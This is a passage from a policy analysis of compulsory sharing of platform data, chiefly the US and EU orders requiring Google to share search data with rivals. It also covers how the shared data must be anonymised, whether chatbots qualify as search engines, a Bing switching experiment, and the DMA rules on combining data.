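Mayer-Schoenberger (2025), in *Why Data Should Be Shared*, argues that governments should make large holders open their data to others. He gives the example of Google, which trained its spellchecker about 20 years ago on its users' typing mistakes and had far more of these than any competitor. Because of the data feedback loop, the company with the most users can end up with the best product even if someone else has better ideas. If several companies could learn from the same mistakes, they would compete on how well they used that data. He also cites surveys suggesting that companies never use at least 80 per cent of the data they collect.

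Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubts that other remedies would work equally well. He argues that breaking up a platform does not stop the loop. Giving people more control over their data achieves little, in his view, because many care about it but few act. New ownership rights would force start-ups to negotiate licences, which large companies can afford more easily. On ownership, he disagrees with Jones and Tonetti, who use a model to argue for letting consumers own their data.

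Mayer-Schoenberger's best-known precedent is a 1950s antitrust settlement that made AT&T let American firms use its transistor patents for free. Start-ups used them to design integrated circuits, which helped create Silicon Valley. Unlike patents, search logs can reveal people's illnesses, and his proposal is mainly about non-personal data. Search logs are personal until somebody removes the identifying details, and much of the argument over sharing them is about whether that is possible.

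### The American order against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in general search and search text advertising. He chose the remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December, according to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026). Mehta limited Google's default-placement contracts to one year but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

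The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that Google must share data with "qualified competitors", companies that can show they will use it to compete in search or AI. These competitors get some information about the pages in Google's search index, the catalogue it draws results from. They also get "user-side data", a record of what people searched for and how they responded to the results.

Google must also license its search results and text advertisements to these competitors for up to five years. A new search engine could show Google's results for queries it cannot yet handle and earn money while building its own system. Competitors may not train large language models on the licensed results.

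The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks Mehta may have cut back the data-sharing proposals too far for them to work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its closest competitor's. A competitor could use information about the pages in Google's index to see which ones it was missing, but it would still have to crawl them itself, and many websites admit only a few crawlers.

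Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to a specific harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google may ask again. The enforcers have also appealed because they object to Google continuing to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

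Many practical questions are still open. A technical committee has a say in how often Google hands over user data, what the licences contain and which companies qualify, according to a filing by the US Department of Justice (2026). In August the two sides were still discussing legal protection for the committee's staff. Google has complained to the trial court that the enforcers want more than the judgment requires. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

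### Google's first European dataset

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

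Google's first dataset left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered in exactly the same words over 13 months. PPC Land reports that this rule and a second threshold for clicks and views removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries and 30 to 40 per cent of all search volume. The dataset therefore kept common queries, which a small search engine already sees often, and dropped most of the rare ones. Klein and colleagues had found that rare queries accounted for most of the quality gap between Google and a smaller engine. Only one company took a licence, and it bought only a small sample.

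In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to offer something more useful. The Commission's guidance, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, describes the new terms.

| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare queries | Google drops nearly all of them | Google drops those with rare terms and very long ones |
| Delay before sharing | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as short as Google's own systems allow |
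| Price | €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarter's data | Google's added costs plus a reasonable return |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they search the web |

### How Google must anonymise the data

In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches, which together described her town, family and interests. The Commission's order sets out three main steps meant to prevent this.

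1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, and separates each person's searches from one another.
2. It deletes searches that contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses, and searches that are unusually long.
3. It makes details such as location less precise, and deletes more searches if necessary, until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95 per cent of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.

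Suppose only one person has ever searched for "can a tortoise eat frozen spinach". Google's old method would have removed the query, but the new one would probably keep it, since every word in it is common. A small search engine could then learn which page answered the question.

The data still loses some of its value. A competitor cannot follow one person through a series of searches, so it is harder to learn how people rephrase a failed query. The second step may hurt chatbots most, because people often ask them long, detailed questions, and Google has to delete the searches most like these. The data also gives viewing times only as ranges and omits links to advertisements.

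The Commission also relies on contracts to protect privacy. A recipient must keep the data apart from its other records, and may not pass it on or try to identify anyone in it. Independent auditors check the recipient before it gets any data, within six months of its first use, and every year after that. A completely safe dataset could be given to anybody, so these rules imply that altering the data does not remove all the risk.

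Google says the risk is serious. In April 2026 it told a newsletter that its security team had linked searches to named users in less than two hours under the Commission's draft rules, and that some of the searches were about sensitive matters such as pregnancy. That test does not show whether the final rules are safe, because the Commission revised the draft after further testing. Google also has a commercial reason to oppose sharing, and PPC Land reports that Google paid several people who responded to the Commission's public consultation. Even so, outsiders should test the final method before anyone relies on it, because nobody can take the data back after a leak.

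Sharing is due to begin in January 2027. On 29 September 2026 Google announced an appeal, arguing that the order would expose private searches "without sufficient anonymisation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order during the case.

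### Whether chatbots count as search engines

Google argued that AI chatbots are virtual assistants and have no right to search data. It said that people use them for different purposes than search engines, and that they cannot handle queries in which someone types a website's name to reach it.

The Commission rejected both arguments. EU law defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, in whatever form the results appear. When someone asks a chatbot about today's news, a search system finds relevant pages and a language model writes an answer from them. The search system does the same job as a traditional search engine, and chatbots can provide links when people ask for them. ChatGPT can therefore qualify as a search engine even though it does much more than search.

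A recipient may use the data only to improve its search service and may not train general-purpose AI models on it. For example, OpenAI could use Google's data to help ChatGPT find better web pages, but not to train its next general model. This limit may be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot reliably verify what data a model was trained on. Auditors can inspect who opened the data and where it was stored, which is easier than looking for traces of it in a finished model.

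To get the data, a company must have at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search service there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. A three-person start-up would not qualify, but OpenAI probably would, so the order could strengthen one very large company against another. Google may charge more to recipients large enough to be gatekeepers, but the rule about training general models probably limits this effect more.

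Researchers disagree about whether the order is wise. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) calls it a useful model for other countries. Coniglio (2026), in *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures*, says the draft went well beyond what the law required and would discourage innovation. Coniglio works at ITIF, a think tank that often opposes regulation of large technology companies.

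Coniglio's objection is weaker for search logs than for some other kinds of data. Google would keep running its search engine and collecting clicks even if it had to share some of them. But if a developer had to share the practice tasks it had paid experts to write, its competitors could wait for it to buy them and then use them too, so developers would commission fewer tasks. Compulsory sharing therefore suits data that a company collects as a by-product of its business much better than data it commissions.

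### What Google's data would do for Bing

Good data helps competition only if people switch to the product it improves. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment on this question with American desktop users. The researchers made some Google users choose a search engine, paid others to try Microsoft's Bing, and changed the default to Bing for still others.

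Making people choose a search engine barely increased Bing's market share. Trying Bing had a larger effect, because many people found it better than they expected and wanted to keep using it. In a summary of the study, ProMarket reports that 40 per cent of the users told to adopt Bing temporarily stayed with it, and that 44 per cent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back. About a third of all users gave no thought to which search engine they preferred.

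From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that if people judged Bing's quality correctly and nothing discouraged them from switching, Bing's market share would rise by 15 percentage points and the average user would gain the equivalent of $6 a year. In a January 2026 revision of the paper, they estimate that removing these obstacles would double Bing's share.

To study the effect of sharing data, they used Microsoft's search records to estimate how much more relevant Bing's results would become with additional data, and how many people would then switch to Bing. They concluded that giving Google's records of queries and clicks to Microsoft "may have a limited effect on market shares", because many Google users would never see Bing's improved results.

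The finding is strong evidence that data sharing alone would not end Google's dominance, but it applies less well to smaller companies. Bing, the second-largest search engine, already has a great deal of data, so a new engine might gain much more from shared data. The experiment also did not cover chatbots, although habit could protect ChatGPT in much the same way. A competitor might also use better data to cut its costs or stop depending on a larger partner's results, and neither benefit would immediately show up in its market share.

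European experience also suggests that users' habits are hard to change. A University of Antwerp analysis cited by PPC Land found that earlier DMA remedies moved roughly six million people in the EU to Firefox but left Google with about 90 per cent of the search market.

### Keeping one company's datasets apart

Keeping datasets apart addresses Radsch's concern about platforms that combine many kinds of data. Under Article 5(2) of the DMA, a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services or from outside companies. It also needs consent to use personal data from such a platform in a service it provides separately. Google, for example, cannot add someone's YouTube history to their search profile without that person's consent.

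Someone who refuses consent must still get an equivalent, less personalised service, and the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. The gatekeeper also cannot rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for its social networks and letting it combine their data for advertising.

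The rule comes partly from a German competition case. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop linking data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites to people's Facebook accounts without their voluntary consent. It argued that people had little choice, because Facebook dominated social networking and demanded this permission from anyone who wanted an account.

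Facebook fought the order in court for years. In July 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken privacy law when deciding whether it has abused its market power. Meta later gave users more control over whether it links their accounts and withdrew its appeal. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024.

Neither the German order nor the DMA clearly prevents a company from training one model on data from several services. The German case was about profiles of individual people and did not address AI training. In May 2025, when the Cologne court let Meta train AI on public posts, it also considered whether putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set broke the DMA. The court's preliminary view was that it did not, because Meta was not linking a person's Facebook posts with their Instagram posts.

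If other courts agree, the consent rule will protect people from detailed profiles but do little to limit training. A model can learn to write from a Facebook post and an Instagram caption even if nothing in the data links them to the same person. *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Zheng, 2025) argues more generally that rules written for advertising platforms, which depend on profiles of individual users, may fit AI badly.

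A regulator could still argue that a chatbot is a separate service and that training it on posts from a gatekeeper's social network needs consent under the rule on using data across services. The rule more clearly covers personalisation. If Google's chatbot uses someone's search history to answer their question, it is using one identifiable person's data, and Google may need their consent. The rule applies only to gatekeepers.

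### Comparing the remedies

The earlier example, with the same error formula, shows how differently the remedies work when a platform has 100 units of data and an entrant has 10.

| Remedy | Platform's data | Entrant's data | Entrant's data-limited error, relative to the platform's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on sales | 100 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| Sharing, if all 100 units remain useful | 100 | 110 | About equal |
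| Sharing, if anonymisation removes 40 units | 100 | 70 | 1.1 times |
| Separation into five equal datasets | 20 in each | 10 | 1.2 times |

Sharing 60 useful units would cut the entrant's data-limited error by 42 per cent. Keeping the platform's datasets apart would narrow the gap almost as much, but only because the platform's error would rise by 57 per cent. The entrant's product would be no better, and the platform's customers would get a worse one. This calculation assumes that the law limits training as well as profiling, and that every user refuses consent. It also assumes that the entrant may train on the shared data, which the European order forbids for general-purpose models.

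| | Ban on selling personal data | Compulsory sharing | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Often favours companies with many users | Helps competitors, if people will switch | Weakens the largest holders but gives competitors no data |
| Privacy | Fewer companies obtain each record | More companies hold altered copies | Companies build less detailed profiles |
| Enforcement | Regulators must find hidden sales | Recipients can report poor data, but terms take years to settle | Outsiders can rarely see how a company combines data |
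| Pace of AI | Slightly slower | Probably faster | Slightly slower, if it covers training |

Sharing conflicts with privacy because the details that identify people are often the details that make data useful. If Google removes more searches from the data it shares, fewer people are at risk, but its competitors learn less. Each company that receives the data is also another place it could be stolen from. A government could reduce both problems by letting competitors train models on the data inside a secure facility and take away only the models, although models can memorise personal details.

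A broad ban on data sales could make a sharing order illegal. Under California's broad definition of a sale, Google might count as selling the search data it is ordered to share, because competitors will pay for it. A legislature that wanted both policies would have to exempt either compulsory sharing or de-identified data from the ban.

Forced sharing need not help a rival country. The European order lets Google refuse to share data with companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity risk. One sign of such a risk is a law, like China's, that makes companies report software vulnerabilities to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. Checking who controls a company resembles the customer checks proposed for data vendors, and a hidden owner could try to evade either check.

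Compulsory sharing conflicts most directly with the goal of slowing AI. Data one company had kept to itself would become available to several, and each could use it to improve its models without having to find substitute data. Sharing could also keep firms innovating by stopping the market from tipping, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. Mayer-Schoenberger wants more companies to develop new ideas from the same data, and someone who wants frontier AI to slow down could oppose sharing for that reason. The European ban on training general-purpose models with the shared data reduces the conflict, but it also stops competitors from using Google's data to improve the models themselves.
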